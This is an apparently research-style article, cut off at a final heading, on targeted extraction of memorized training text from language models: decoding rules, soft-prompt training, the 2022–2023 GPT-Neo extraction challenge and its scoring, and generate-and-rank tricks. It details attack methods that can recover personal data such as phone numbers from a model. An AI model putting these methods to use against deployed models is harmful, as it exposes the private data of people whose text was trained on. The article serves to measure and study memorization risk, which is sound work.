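# Targeted extraction of training text from language models with optimized prompts and soft prompts

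## What targeted extraction is and what the attacker needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large body of text, often hundreds of gigabytes of web pages, books and computer code, and it can then continue any passage a user types in. Most of its output is new wording, but given the right input, it may reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses that appeared on a web page. Training data extraction is the deliberate recovery of such stretches from the model.

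In a targeted extraction attack, the attacker chooses in advance which training text to recover. Usually the attacker has the opening of a passage, called the prefix, and tries to recover the exact text that followed it, called the suffix.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely its token is to come next.

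Suppose a web page in the training data contained the sentence "My phone number is 555-0142", and the tokenizer splits the number into "555", "-01" and "42". The attacker knows the first four words. After those words, the model gives "not" a probability of 0.40 (many people write that their number is not listed) and "555" a probability of 0.35. After "555", "-01" has a probability of 0.90, and after that "42" has a probability of 0.80. The probability of the whole suffix is therefore 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.252.

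The loss of a sequence is the negative logarithm of its probability, here −ln 0.252, or about 1.38. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the loss small across the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to this task would be to memorize which token follows each prefix in the training set.

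Long sequences have larger losses simply because they contain more tokens. Perplexity corrects for length: it is the exponential of the average loss per token. For tokens x₁ to xₙ, with f as the probability that the model assigns,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

For the phone number this gives exp(1.38 / 3), about 1.58. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a string came from the training data. When Carlini and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 and selected samples with low perplexity, only 9 of 100 samples from their simplest generation method were memorized. GPT-2 also gave low perplexity to repetitive strings.

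### From probabilities to text

A decoding rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the invented case, it takes "not", then perhaps "listed" (0.30) and "in" (0.40), so the phone number never appears, even though this continuation has a probability of 0.048, about a fifth of the phone number's.

Finding the most probable sequence exactly is intractable, so people approximate it with beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at each step. With two beams, the search keeps both "not" and "555" after the first step. After the second step, "555-01" has probability 0.315 and "not listed" has 0.12, and the search returns the correct number.

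Other rules draw the next token at random. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities would return the phone number about once in four attempts. A temperature setting divides the logits by a constant before the softmax; values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities, so k = 2 raises the chance of drawing "555" from 0.35 to 0.47. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.6, it keeps two tokens at the first step and one at each later step, so the full number comes out 47% of the time.

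The choice of decoding rule affects how much memorization an experiment finds. The simplest attack, plain prompting, gives the model the true prefix and reads off the continuation. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) calls this the typical protocol, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that an exact match under greedy decoding is still the most common test. That test can miss text the model has memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. From a 50-token prefix, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the true suffix and failed at the 37th, where the true token ranked second. Every later true token ranked first, but greedy decoding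 had already diverged from the suffix. Top-k sampling with k = 40 had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix in one draw, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

If one draw yields the suffix with probability q, then n independent draws yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For the invented phone number, eight draws are enough for a 90% chance of producing it at least once.

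### Memorized, extractable, targeted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a training string memorized if some prompt makes the model output it verbatim. This definition is too broad if any prompt is allowed, because a prompt that tells a model to repeat a given sentence can make it output any sentence. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged this in a footnote to their GPT-2 study, and they avoided the problem by using only short prefixes. The problem is worse when an attacker optimizes the prompt.

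More exact definitions restrict which prompts count. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as "extractable with k tokens of context" if it directly follows some k-token prefix in the training data and greedy decoding from that prefix produces it. Nasr and colleagues (2023) call this property discoverable memorization. They reserve "extractable" for text that an adversary can obtain without access to the training set, using a prompt that the adversary constructs. Percentages of "extractable" text from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

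A targeted attack succeeds only if it recovers the suffix that belongs to a given prefix, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it extracts any training text. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's answer as the suffix s that maximizes f(s | p) for the prefix p. This assumes that the true suffix is also the most probable one. If the model did not memorize the passage, that assumption is usually wrong, and better decoding will not recover the suffix.

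Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a public contest to attack the open model GPT-Neo, favoured targeted attacks for two reasons. Its organisers considered recovering information on a chosen subject a more serious security problem than recovering an arbitrary string that may be of no interest. They also pointed out that targeted attacks are easier to check, because a result needs only to be compared with the one correct suffix, whereas verifying an untargeted result meant searching the whole of The Pile, GPT-Neo's 800-gigabyte training set.

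The security argument holds up well, though a targeted attacker must already know something about the target. The argument from convenience has weakened. Nasr and colleagues built a sorted index of the training data, called a suffix array, which makes it fast to search trillions of tokens. When they reran the older untargeted method on open models with this index, it recovered far more training text than anyone had previously confirmed. Scoring against one correct suffix also misses some memorized text. For passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, while 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training set. A targeted test would count about half of those memorized outputs as failures, unless its designers chose prefixes that have only one continuation.

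### Soft prompts

To get better results than plain prompting gives, an attacker can add ordinary words in front of the prefix or add a soft prompt, which consists of trained numbers instead of words.

Soft prompts come from work on adapting models to new tasks. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) set out to adapt a large model without retraining it. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding vector. Lester and colleagues placed a few extra vectors before the embeddings of the real text and trained only those, keeping the model's own weights frozen. They computed how the loss on the desired output changed with each entry (its gradient), adjusted the entries slightly to reduce the loss, and repeated this over many examples. Because the new vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, training can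 move them anywhere, and Lester and colleagues could not find a readable meaning in most of the results.

A soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters when used with a version of Google's T5 that has 11 billion. At that model size, prompt tuning performed as well on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, as retraining every weight. Prefix tuning, a closely related method that Li and Liang published in 2021, also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it inserts trained values at every layer instead of only at the input.

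Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, applied the idea to extraction, with the true suffix as the desired output. In the invented example, a prompt that raised the probability of "555" from 0.35 to slightly above that of "not" would be enough for greedy decoding to return the whole number. They trained one shared prompt on many known passages and tested it on prefixes not used to train it. The prompt is unlikely to contain the suffixes of those new passages, so a gain on them is reasonable evidence that the missing text was in the model's weights. A prompt optimized to produce a single string that the attacker already has does not provide this evidence.

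### What the attacker must have

Training a soft prompt requires the model's gradients and a way to input raw vectors, and a service that accepts only typed text provides neither. The attacker's access therefore determines which attacks are possible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access allows sending queries and reading outputs, white-box access is full access, including activations and gradients, and grey-box access covers partial views in between, such as token probabilities. Papers differ on what counts as grey-box. Carlini and colleagues described their 2020 attack as black-box even though it relied on the probabilities of arbitrary sequences, while *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) calls an attacker with outputs and probabilities grey-box.

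Token probabilities let an attacker compute perplexity and rank candidate suffixes by it. Commercial services often supply only some of these probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that some services return scores for only the top-ranked tokens, with cutoffs that differ between providers, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) treats such a truncated list as the realistic case. An attacker who sees only text can still estimate a suffix's probability by sampling many times and counting how often it appears. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 250 Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 generations each, and the estimates agreed with the values calculated from the model's probabilities.

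Besides access, the attacker needs a nearly intact prefix. More and colleagues found that masking or deleting random tokens in the prefix sharply reduced extraction. The attacker also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. As Hayes and colleagues note, the attacker can try out a phone or credit card number. For most other text, the attacker has to rely on a score. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to generate many candidate suffixes and then rank them, typically with a membership inference method. Such a method estimates whether a given text was in the training data.

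Most attacks that train a prompt also assume that the attacker already has some genuine prefix–suffix pairs from the training set. Ozdayi and colleagues used more than ten thousand, as did Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023) in *ETHICIST*. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that large training sets generally include public data such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that an attacker can download and cut into pairs. This is convincing for models trained on the open web, even if the developer keeps the exact training set secret, because a fair share of the pairs the attacker guesses should be in it. It is much less convincing for a model trained further on a company's own email, because the attacker would need real messages from that collection.

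### Origins, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, a small model by present standards, sorted them by six scores and examined 1,800 candidates. With the help of GPT-2's creators they confirmed that 604 were memorized, including one that contained a person's name, address, phone and fax numbers. They designed the attack to be untargeted. GPT-2 had memorized this text even though its loss on training data was only about 10% lower than on fresh text, which contradicted a common belief that a model has not memorized anything if it performs about as well on new text as on its training text.

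In 2022 Carlini and colleagues measured memorization by prompting models with true prefixes from their training sets. Memorization grew steadily with model size, the number of times a passage recurred in the data, and prefix length. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 33% of suffixes from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The weighting inflates these percentages, and the team estimated that at least 1% of The Pile as a whole was extractable from that model. OPT, trained on an overlapping but deduplicated collection, memorized far less of The Pile, even at 66 billion parameters. One percent of The Pile is several gigabytes of text, while the best practical attack had confirmed about 600 passages from GPT-2. The organisers of the Google Research challenge cited that gap when they announced the contest in August 2022.

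## The 2022–2023 training data extraction challenge on GPT-Neo

Eight researchers organised the contest: Nicholas Carlini, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Daphne Ippolito, Matthew Jagielski, Katherine Lee, Milad Nasr, Florian Tramèr and Chiyuan Zhang. Several of them had worked on the GPT-2 extraction study of 2020 and the memorization measurements of 2022. They put the rules, data and scoring code in a public Google Research repository, with a note that Google did not officially support the project. The contest was part of the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in February 2023.

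The organisers announced the challenge, which had no prize, on 22 August 2022 and released the training examples with it. Teams could practise in a validation round from 14 November to 9 December. For the final round, they had to hand in their code by 20 January 2023. They were then due to receive the test prefixes on 23 January and had until the end of 27 January to run the code and send in their answers.

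The target was GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI trained on The Pile. For each passage, a team received a 50-token prefix and had to return the 50 tokens that follow it in The Pile. An answer was correct only if all 50 tokens (roughly 35 or 40 English words) matched.

The organisers said the dataset had 20,000 passages, but the three sets they described total 17,000: 15,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Later papers therefore differ, with Zhang and colleagues counting 15,000 public pairs and Yu and colleagues dividing 20,000 passages into 19,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The training passages came with their suffixes, and teams could use them however they liked, for example to train a prompt or a classifier.

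### How the organisers chose the passages

The organisers meant the passages to be "somewhat easy-to-extract", and they set two conditions. First, the 50-token prefix had to have only one continuation in The Pile. A legal notice that precedes thousands of different emails would fail, because no attacker could know which email to return. Second, GPT-Neo had to produce the suffix exactly when given a prefix of some length, possibly longer than 50 tokens.

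A Delft University of Technology team that took part in the contest describes the procedure in more detail in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024). According to the paper, the organisers collected 150-token sequences that occur at least five times in The Pile and split each into three 50-token parts. They gave GPT-Neo the first two parts and kept the sequence if the model produced the third by greedy decoding. Contestants then had to recover the third part from the second alone. Some of these details may be wrong, since the organisers' own loading script attaches 100 tokens of earlier context to each passage, not 50.

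Yu and colleagues describe the same data differently, writing that every 100-token passage appears only once in the training set, and they present their attack as extracting such text. The published rules do not support this, because a prefix with a single continuation can still occur many times, followed by the same text each time. The difference matters because repetition is one of the main causes of memorization. If the Delft account is right, results on this benchmark are about repeated text and are weak evidence about text that occurs once in the training data, such as a private email.

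Both conditions push success rates far above those on ordinary training text. The second matters more because it removes every passage that GPT-Neo could not reproduce from a longer context, and those make up the great majority of The Pile. Zhang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their results. If 1% of all passages passed the contest's filter, as estimated in 2022 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, an attack that recovers half of the benchmark would recover about 0.5% of randomly chosen passages, plus any it got right among those the filter rejected. The 1% is only an assumption for the smaller model, but the gap between 50% and 0.5% shows that a benchmark score does not measure the share of The Pile that an attacker can recover.

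The Delft team gave several models only the 1,000 validation prefixes and decoded greedily. GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 45.6% of the suffixes exactly. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a different collection of web pages, completed 0.1% at its smallest size and 1.8% at 1.5 billion parameters. So very little of GPT-Neo's score comes from text that a model could guess without having trained on it.

Plain prompting therefore fails on more than half of the passages when the earlier context is withheld, although the model had completed all of them from a longer prefix. The organisers argued that a strong enough attack should be able to complete every suffix from its 50-token prefix. Their selection method doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that the suffix is in the model's weights and can be retrieved with a longer prefix. The 50-token prefix may not provide enough of a cue, and no attack on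 GPT-Neo 1.3B in the papers discussed here has come close to completing every suffix.

### Rules and scoring

Each team submitted a list of answers, the code that produced them, a two-to-five-page description and the names of its members. The code had to finish within 24 hours on the organisers' hardware, which they provisionally described as something like a P100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics card from 2016, with fewer than ten CPU cores. They chose 24 hours because most existing attacks stopped improving after a little more than 10 hours, so a team would gain little just by writing faster code.

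Teams could not query any other model trained on The Pile, because larger models memorize more and would have made the task easier. Later measurements by the Delft team support this. With plain prompting, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, another EleutherAI model family trained on The Pile, completed 72.8% of the validation suffixes. Teams could use models trained on other data if that data had little overlap with The Pile, so an attack could compare GPT-Neo's probabilities with those of an unrelated model.

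Contestants needed a copy of The Pile to build the training examples, so they could have cheated by searching it for the test prefixes. Many passages were also on the open web. The organisers asked teams not to look up the answers, and required their code before releasing the test prefixes to check that it produced the answers submitted. They said a determined cheat would probably still go unnoticed.

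To rank teams by one number, the organisers fixed the running time and the number of mistakes, then compared how many suffixes each team recovered. Each team sorted its answers from most to least confident, and the scoring program counted the correct ones in that order until it reached the 100th wrong one. This count is called the score at 100 errors, and it can be at most 1,000 on a test set of 1,000 passages.

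The order of a team's answers affects its score. Suppose that the limit is two errors and that a team's six answers, sorted by confidence, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The program stops at the fifth answer, and the score is 3. If the team had ranked its last answer above the second wrong one, the same answers would have scored 4. The exact extraction rate is four out of six in both cases.

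Teams could skip passages or submit several suffixes for the same one. Every wrong suffix counted toward the 100-error limit, so a second guess was worth including only if it was more likely to be right than the answers near the point where scoring would stop. The Delft team submitted one suffix per prefix for simplicity.

At the limit of 100 errors, existing attacks had a recall of about 35%, or about 350 correct answers out of 1,000, which the organisers thought left plenty of room for improvement. They also published baseline code that makes up to 100 guesses per prefix and takes a few hours to run on a P100 GPU.

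### Reading the scores in later papers

Papers that use the contest's data report the same quantity under several names, and some use the same name for different quantities. In *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) report a "recall at a 10% false positive rate" of 0.405 for their own entry and 0.301 for the baseline. They go down the sorted list of answers and stop once the errors reach 10%, which is 100 errors on their 1,000 test prefixes, so the figures stand for 405 and 301 correct answers.

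The name is misleading because a false positive rate normally means the share of wrong answers that a method accepts as right, whereas the 10% here is a share of all the prefixes. Before any ranking, 498 of the team's 1,000 chosen suffixes were correct and 502 were wrong, so accepting 100 wrong ones gives a false positive rate of about 20%.

Yu and colleagues call e/(e + 100) recall, where e is the score at 100 errors. To recover the score from a reported value r, written as a fraction, the formula is

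e = 100 · r / (1 − r).

Their baseline recall of 76.5% therefore means about 326 correct answers, and a second, weaker baseline of 65.6% means about 191. They swap the usual meanings of precision and recall. Their "recall" is the share of correct answers in the list up to the point where scoring stops, which most people would call precision. Their "precision" is the number of correct suffixes divided by the number of prefixes, which is the exact extraction rate and which the organisers and Zhang and colleagues call recall.

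The formula also compresses differences between strong attacks. Near 76%, one percentage point represents about 18 correct answers. Yu and colleagues' best method for that model on this measure scores 77.6%, about one point above the stronger baseline they compare it with and 12 points above the weaker one. It gets 346 answers correct, against 326 for the stronger baseline and 191 for the weaker. Even a perfect attack, with all 1,000 suffixes right and 100 further wrong guesses, would score only 90.9%.

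The table converts the figures that four sources give for a simple attack on GPT-Neo 1.3B, one that ranks its guesses without training anything.

| Source | Label in the source | What it measures | Reported figure | Correct answers per 1,000 prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research | recall at 100 incorrect guesses | score at 100 errors, divided by the number of prefixes | about 35% | about 350 |
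| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | recall at 10% false positive rate | score at 100 errors, divided by the number of prefixes | 0.301 | 301 |
| Zhang and colleagues | recall with early stopping | score at 100 errors, divided by the number of prefixes | 32.2% | 322 |
| Yu and colleagues | recall | e/(e + 100) | 76.5% | 326 |
| Yu and colleagues | precision | exact extraction rate | 37.0% | 370 |
| Zhang and colleagues | recall | exact extraction rate | 51.3% | 513 |

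After conversion, the four scores at 100 errors lie between about 300 and 350, even though the labels run from 30% to 76.5%. Part of the remaining spread comes from different test passages. The Delft team writes that the organisers never released the final test set, so researchers have made their own. The team held back the last 1,000 training examples, as the organisers had suggested, and its entry later scored 413 on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided the 15,000 public examples into 12,600 for training, 1,400 for validation and 1,000 for testing. With 1,000 passages and a success rate of around a third, the choice of passages alone typically moves a result by about 15 answers in either direction. A gap of 20 is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better when the scores come from different papers, and stronger evidence when a single paper tests both attacks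 on the same passages.

Zhang and colleagues' simple attack found 513 correct suffixes and Yu and colleagues' found 370, but the two had almost the same number of correct answers when scoring stopped at the 100th error. Most of Zhang and colleagues' additional correct suffixes must have come after that point. An attacker without the true answers would have had trouble telling these suffixes from the wrong ones around them, so the exact extraction rate alone overstates what the attack achieves in practice.

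### Who won

Little public information is available about the final ranking. The organisers had planned to publish every team's validation score on 14 December 2022. In May 2024, more than a year after the test round, the contest's page still held the rules and the original timetable but no final ranking. By contrast, Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* (2023) named the winners of another competition at the same conference, on membership inference.

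The statement about a winner comes from the Delft team. In 2024, Al-Kaswan and colleagues wrote that the winning entry generated 100 suffixes for each prefix and trained a binary classifier to choose among them. They cite their own 2023 paper for this, so they are evidently describing their own entry. Delft's research catalogue lists that paper, *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, as a contribution to the conference, which ran in Raleigh from 8 to 10 February 2023. The paper reports a 34% improvement over the baseline but does not mention a placing.

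The claim is plausible, since a team that took part in the conference would probably have heard the result, but it remains the team's own account. There is no comparable account for second or third place. Other papers report higher scores on the contest's data, including Zhang and colleagues, who report 538 for a trained soft prompt. These scores come from the researchers' own test splits, not the contest's scoring, so they do not show that these methods won or would have won.

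### Use as a benchmark since 2023

Yu and colleagues used the challenge data in 2023 to compare about a dozen ways of sampling and ranking suffixes. Zhang and colleagues used it to test soft prompts on models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Both groups kept the 50-token format and the limit of 100 errors.

The Delft team used the validation set to compare how much different models had memorized. It gave each model every prefix once, decoded greedily and counted the suffixes that matched exactly. All models were tested on the same passages, and memorization grew with size. GPT-Neo completed 17.2% of the suffixes with 125 million parameters, 45.6% with 1.3 billion and 56.3% with 2.7 billion. The comparison is less exact for models whose tokenizer differs from GPT-Neo's, because the team had to convert the passages into those models' tokens and drop the ones that became too short.

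One comparison tested whether removing duplicates from the training data prevents memorization. EleutherAI trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of The Pile without duplicate documents. At 6.9 billion parameters, the model trained on this version completed 71.8% of the suffixes, against 72.8% for the ordinary model. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that EleutherAI removed only whole duplicate files, so passages that recur in different files, such as licence notices, would have stayed in. The contest is a hard test of this kind of cleaning because the organisers selected repeated sequences.

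Researchers can also use the same passages to measure how much a model forgets. Salesforce trained its CodeGen models first on The Pile, then on code in several programming languages, and finally on Python alone. With plain prompts and greedy decoding, the 16-billion-parameter version completed 77.9% of the contest's suffixes after the first stage, 35.1% after the second and 22.3% after the third. This test cannot show whether later training removed the passages the model no longer completed from its weights or only made them harder to retrieve.

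Al-Kaswan and colleagues also recorded an approximate measure, BLEU-4, which scores the overlap of short runs of words between the output and the true suffix. Across the natural-language models, it correlated at 0.98 with the exact-match rate. But a model's absolute BLEU-4 score is a poor sign of memorization. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.33 while reproducing only 0.1% of the suffixes exactly, so a fair amount of overlap arises without any memory of the passage.

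The Delft team applied the contest's method to source code. It took 150-token spans from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 that a CodeGen model with about 2 billion parameters could complete when given 100 tokens. When given 50 tokens, that model completed 30.3% of the spans, and the largest CodeGen model completed 47.1%. The team did not check that each prefix had only one continuation, because it lacked the full training data for many of the models and the search would have taken too much computation. Some of the answers it marked wrong may therefore be memorized code from another file, an error the contest's first condition was meant to prevent.

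The benchmark only works for models trained on The Pile, which rules out most commercial models because their developers keep their training data secret. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that, by December 2023, The Pile was no longer publicly available after a takedown request over Books3, a collection of books it included. The organisers had distributed their passages mainly as pointers into The Pile, so anyone without a copy now depends on an unofficial repository of the passages, which a collaborator at ETH Zürich maintains.

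Research on the generate-and-rank procedure continued after the contest. In December 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* compared membership inference methods for the ranking step.

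## Sampling many continuations and picking one, without changing the prompt

An attacker can improve on plain prompting by sampling many continuations of the same prefix and picking one. This generate-and-rank procedure fails if the model never generates the true suffix or if the ranking places a wrong candidate above it.

### The Delft entry: contrastive search and a classifier

For their contest entry, Al-Kaswan and colleagues generated 100 candidates per prefix with contrastive search, a decoding rule meant to prevent the repetition that greedy decoding and beam search often produce in long passages. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) introduced the rule, and *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) later tested it on off-the-shelf models in 16 languages.

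At each step the rule takes the k most probable tokens, with k usually between 3 and 10, and gives each token v a score:

score(v) = (1 − α) · p(v) − α · (highest similarity between v and any earlier token)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for the token. The similarity compares the model's internal vectors for two tokens and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The rule picks the token with the highest score. When α = 0, there is no penalty and the rule is the same as greedy decoding.

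In the invented phone-number example, "not" had a probability of 0.40 and "555" had 0.35. Suppose α is 0.6, and the highest similarity to an earlier word is 0.50 for "not" and 0.40 for "555". Then "not" scores 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14 and "555" scores 0.14 − 0.24 = −0.10, so the rule picks "555" and goes on to produce the number. If the two similarities were swapped, it would pick "not". The rule does not inherently favour training text, and its penalty could make licence notices and code harder to extract because they are repetitive.

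Contrastive search also has no random element, so 100 runs on one prefix should give the same suffix every time. But the team's candidates varied. In a trial on 100 prefixes, a single candidate was right for 28 of them, at least one of ten candidates for 58, and at least one of a hundred for 69. The paper does not explain this variation. Most likely, the software drew tokens at random from the top four. If so, sampling accounts for some of the success that the paper attributes to contrastive search.

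The trial is weak evidence for contrastive search. With only 100 prefixes, each result varies by about five points by chance. Other settings of α and k gave between 46 and 52 correct with ten candidates, and sampling from the ten most probable tokens gave 50. Beam search with ten beams gave 67, but the team found it too slow and memory-intensive to use. Contrastive search also needs access to the model's internal representations, so an attacker who receives only text and token probabilities could not run it.

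On the 1,000 passages the team held back for testing, the pool of 100 candidates contained the true suffix for 669 prefixes. The team then kept only the candidate with the lowest loss for each prefix, which was correct for 498. The model never generated the true suffix for 331 prefixes, and for another 171 it generated the true suffix but assigned a lower loss to another candidate.

A trained classifier then estimated how likely each of the 1,000 remaining answers was to be correct, and the team sorted them by that estimate. The classifier used four features:

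- the text of the prefix;
- the text of the candidate suffix;
- the model's loss on the suffix;
- the number of distinct suffixes among the 100 candidates.

The team trained the classifier on the other 14,000 public passages, whose true suffixes it knew. It used Auto-sklearn, software that tries many standard classifiers and combines the best ones. After ten minutes, Auto-sklearn chose gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. To see which features mattered, the team shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the classifier performed. The loss was by far the most important feature, the two texts helped a little, and the number of distinct suffixes contributed almost nothing.

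This attack scored 405 at 100 errors, compared with 301 for the baseline. It scored 413 on the contest's validation set. A much simpler classifier, logistic regression on word frequencies, scored 397 after three seconds of training, so the choice among the better classifiers made little difference. Generating the candidates took about an hour on an Nvidia RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card.

The gain of 104 answers comes from both a different candidate pool and a better ordering, and the paper does not give the score for its own pool sorted by loss alone. A comparison with Yu and colleagues suggests that most of the gain came from the ordering. Their beam search with five beams found 513 correct suffixes, but ranking by perplexity placed only about 322 of them before the 100th error. The Delft attack found slightly fewer correct suffixes, 498, but placed 405 of them before the 100th error.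 The difference of 83 is probably too large to come only from the teams' different test passages.

### Which changes to sampling helped

Yu and colleagues started from an attack that samples each token from the ten most probable and ranks the resulting suffixes by perplexity, then changed one part of it at a time.

Their paper reports two baselines for this attack, with exact extraction rates of 19.5% and 37.0%, and does not explain why they differ. Most tables that use the lower figure are labeled "single trial", and most that use the higher one are labeled "5 trials". In the baseline code that Google Research published for the contest, "num-trials" sets the number of guesses per prefix. The 19.5% therefore probably comes from sampling one suffix per prefix, and the 37.0% from sampling five and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. The labels are inconsistent, though, since the tables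 for beam search and ranking methods are labeled "single trial" but list 37.0%. A trick can be compared fairly only with the baseline in its own table.

The table below groups the main results by baseline. The last column converts the paper's "recall" to the contest's score.

| Change | Exact extraction rate | Score at 100 errors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower baseline** | 19.5% | 191 |
| Averaging over four context windows | 47.4% | 346 |
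| Look-ahead, 30 tokens considered | 36.7% | 270 |
| Position shifting | 16.4% | 64 |
| **Higher baseline** | 37.0% | 326 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 48.9% | 324 |
| Beam search, two beams | 50.6% | 320 |
| Automatic tuning of five sampling settings | 49.4% | 327 |
| Reward for high-confidence tokens | 40.6% | 341 |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 37.3% | 326 |
| Repetition penalty 1.5 | 34.7% | 312 |

Lowering the temperature helped because an exact match requires 50 correct tokens in a row, and sampling can pick a wrong token at any step. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.9 at every step and one other token has the remaining 0.1. Sampling from these probabilities returns the whole suffix 0.5% of the time. A temperature of 0.3 raises the true token's probability to 0.9993, so sampling returns the whole suffix 97% of the time.

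Top-p sampling worked best with p near 0.6, where it improved the extraction rate by 31% over the baseline (to roughly 48%). At that setting, if a token has a probability of 0.6 or more, it is the only one kept, so sampling is greedy at that position. Sampling is random only at less certain positions, where a second attempt might give a different result. A larger p introduces random errors at easy positions, and a much smaller p removes all variety.

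Developers cut training text into fixed-length blocks, so a passage may have started at a different point in training than it does in the attacker's prompt. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues averaged over context windows. For each new token, they ran the model on the full context and again with the first one, two and three tokens removed. They then averaged the four sets of probabilities, giving each set a weight 10% smaller than the one before. In the phone-number example, suppose the four runs give "555" probabilities of 0.35, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.44, and give "not" 0.40, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.35. The weighted averages are 0.41 and 0.37, so "555" is now more probable than "not", although it was less probable with the full context. A variant in which each run votes for its five most probable tokens did almost as well, at 46.7%.

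Yu and colleagues call this trick significantly more useful than the others, but that judgement depends on the lower baseline, against which the gain is 143%. Its absolute result, 47.4%, is below what a low temperature or a second beam achieved. It may still be the most efficient of the three if it needed only one suffix per prefix. However, greedy decoding also needs only one, and it completed 45.6% of the contest's validation suffixes when the Delft team tried it.

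Both of Yu and colleagues' baselines score well below greedy decoding because they sample at random from ten tokens. Their beam-search table lists 37.0% for a single beam, which would normally mean greedy decoding, but the row nearly matches the sampled baseline and probably is that baseline. Much of the gain from their tricks made up for this shortfall, and the best tricks beat greedy decoding by about five or six points.

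Look-ahead is meant for cases where the model gets one or two tokens wrong and then continues correctly. It scores each candidate token partly by how well the next token fits after it. The extraction rate rose from 33.1% with ten candidates to 36.7% with 30, but the larger number also required more computation.

Position shifting cut the score at 100 errors by two thirds. GPT-Neo adds a signal to each token that encodes its position in the block, and the position a passage had in training is unknown, so Yu and colleagues tried several starting positions for each prefix and used the one at which the prefix had the lowest perplexity. The suffixes had fewer wrong tokens on average (21 out of 50, down from 27), but fewer of them were exactly right.

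A repetition penalty lowers the chance of any token that has already appeared. A mild penalty made no real difference, and a stronger one lowered the extraction rate by a few points. A setting of 0.9, which rewards repetition instead, nearly halved the rate, to 19.8%.

Among the ranking methods, only the reward for high-confidence tokens made a noticeable difference. It improves a suffix's score by 0.1 for each token that the model gives a probability above 0.9 and well above that of any alternative. Dividing perplexity by the text's compressed size, multiplying it by that size, and ignoring unusually improbable tokens each changed the extraction rate by 0.1 points.

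Each pair of tricks did worse than either trick alone. Context windows with two beams gave 46.7%, context windows with automatic tuning 46.5%, and automatic tuning with two beams 46.4%. Yu and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible reason is that most of these tricks steer the output towards the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a second trick has little left to correct and can introduce errors.

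A low temperature, a second beam and automatic tuning each added 119 to 136 correct suffixes per 1,000 prefixes over the higher baseline, but the score at 100 errors again hardly changed, staying between 320 and 327. The added suffixes had moderate perplexities, so they ranked low in the sorted list, mixed in with wrong ones.

### Eleven ways to rank the candidates

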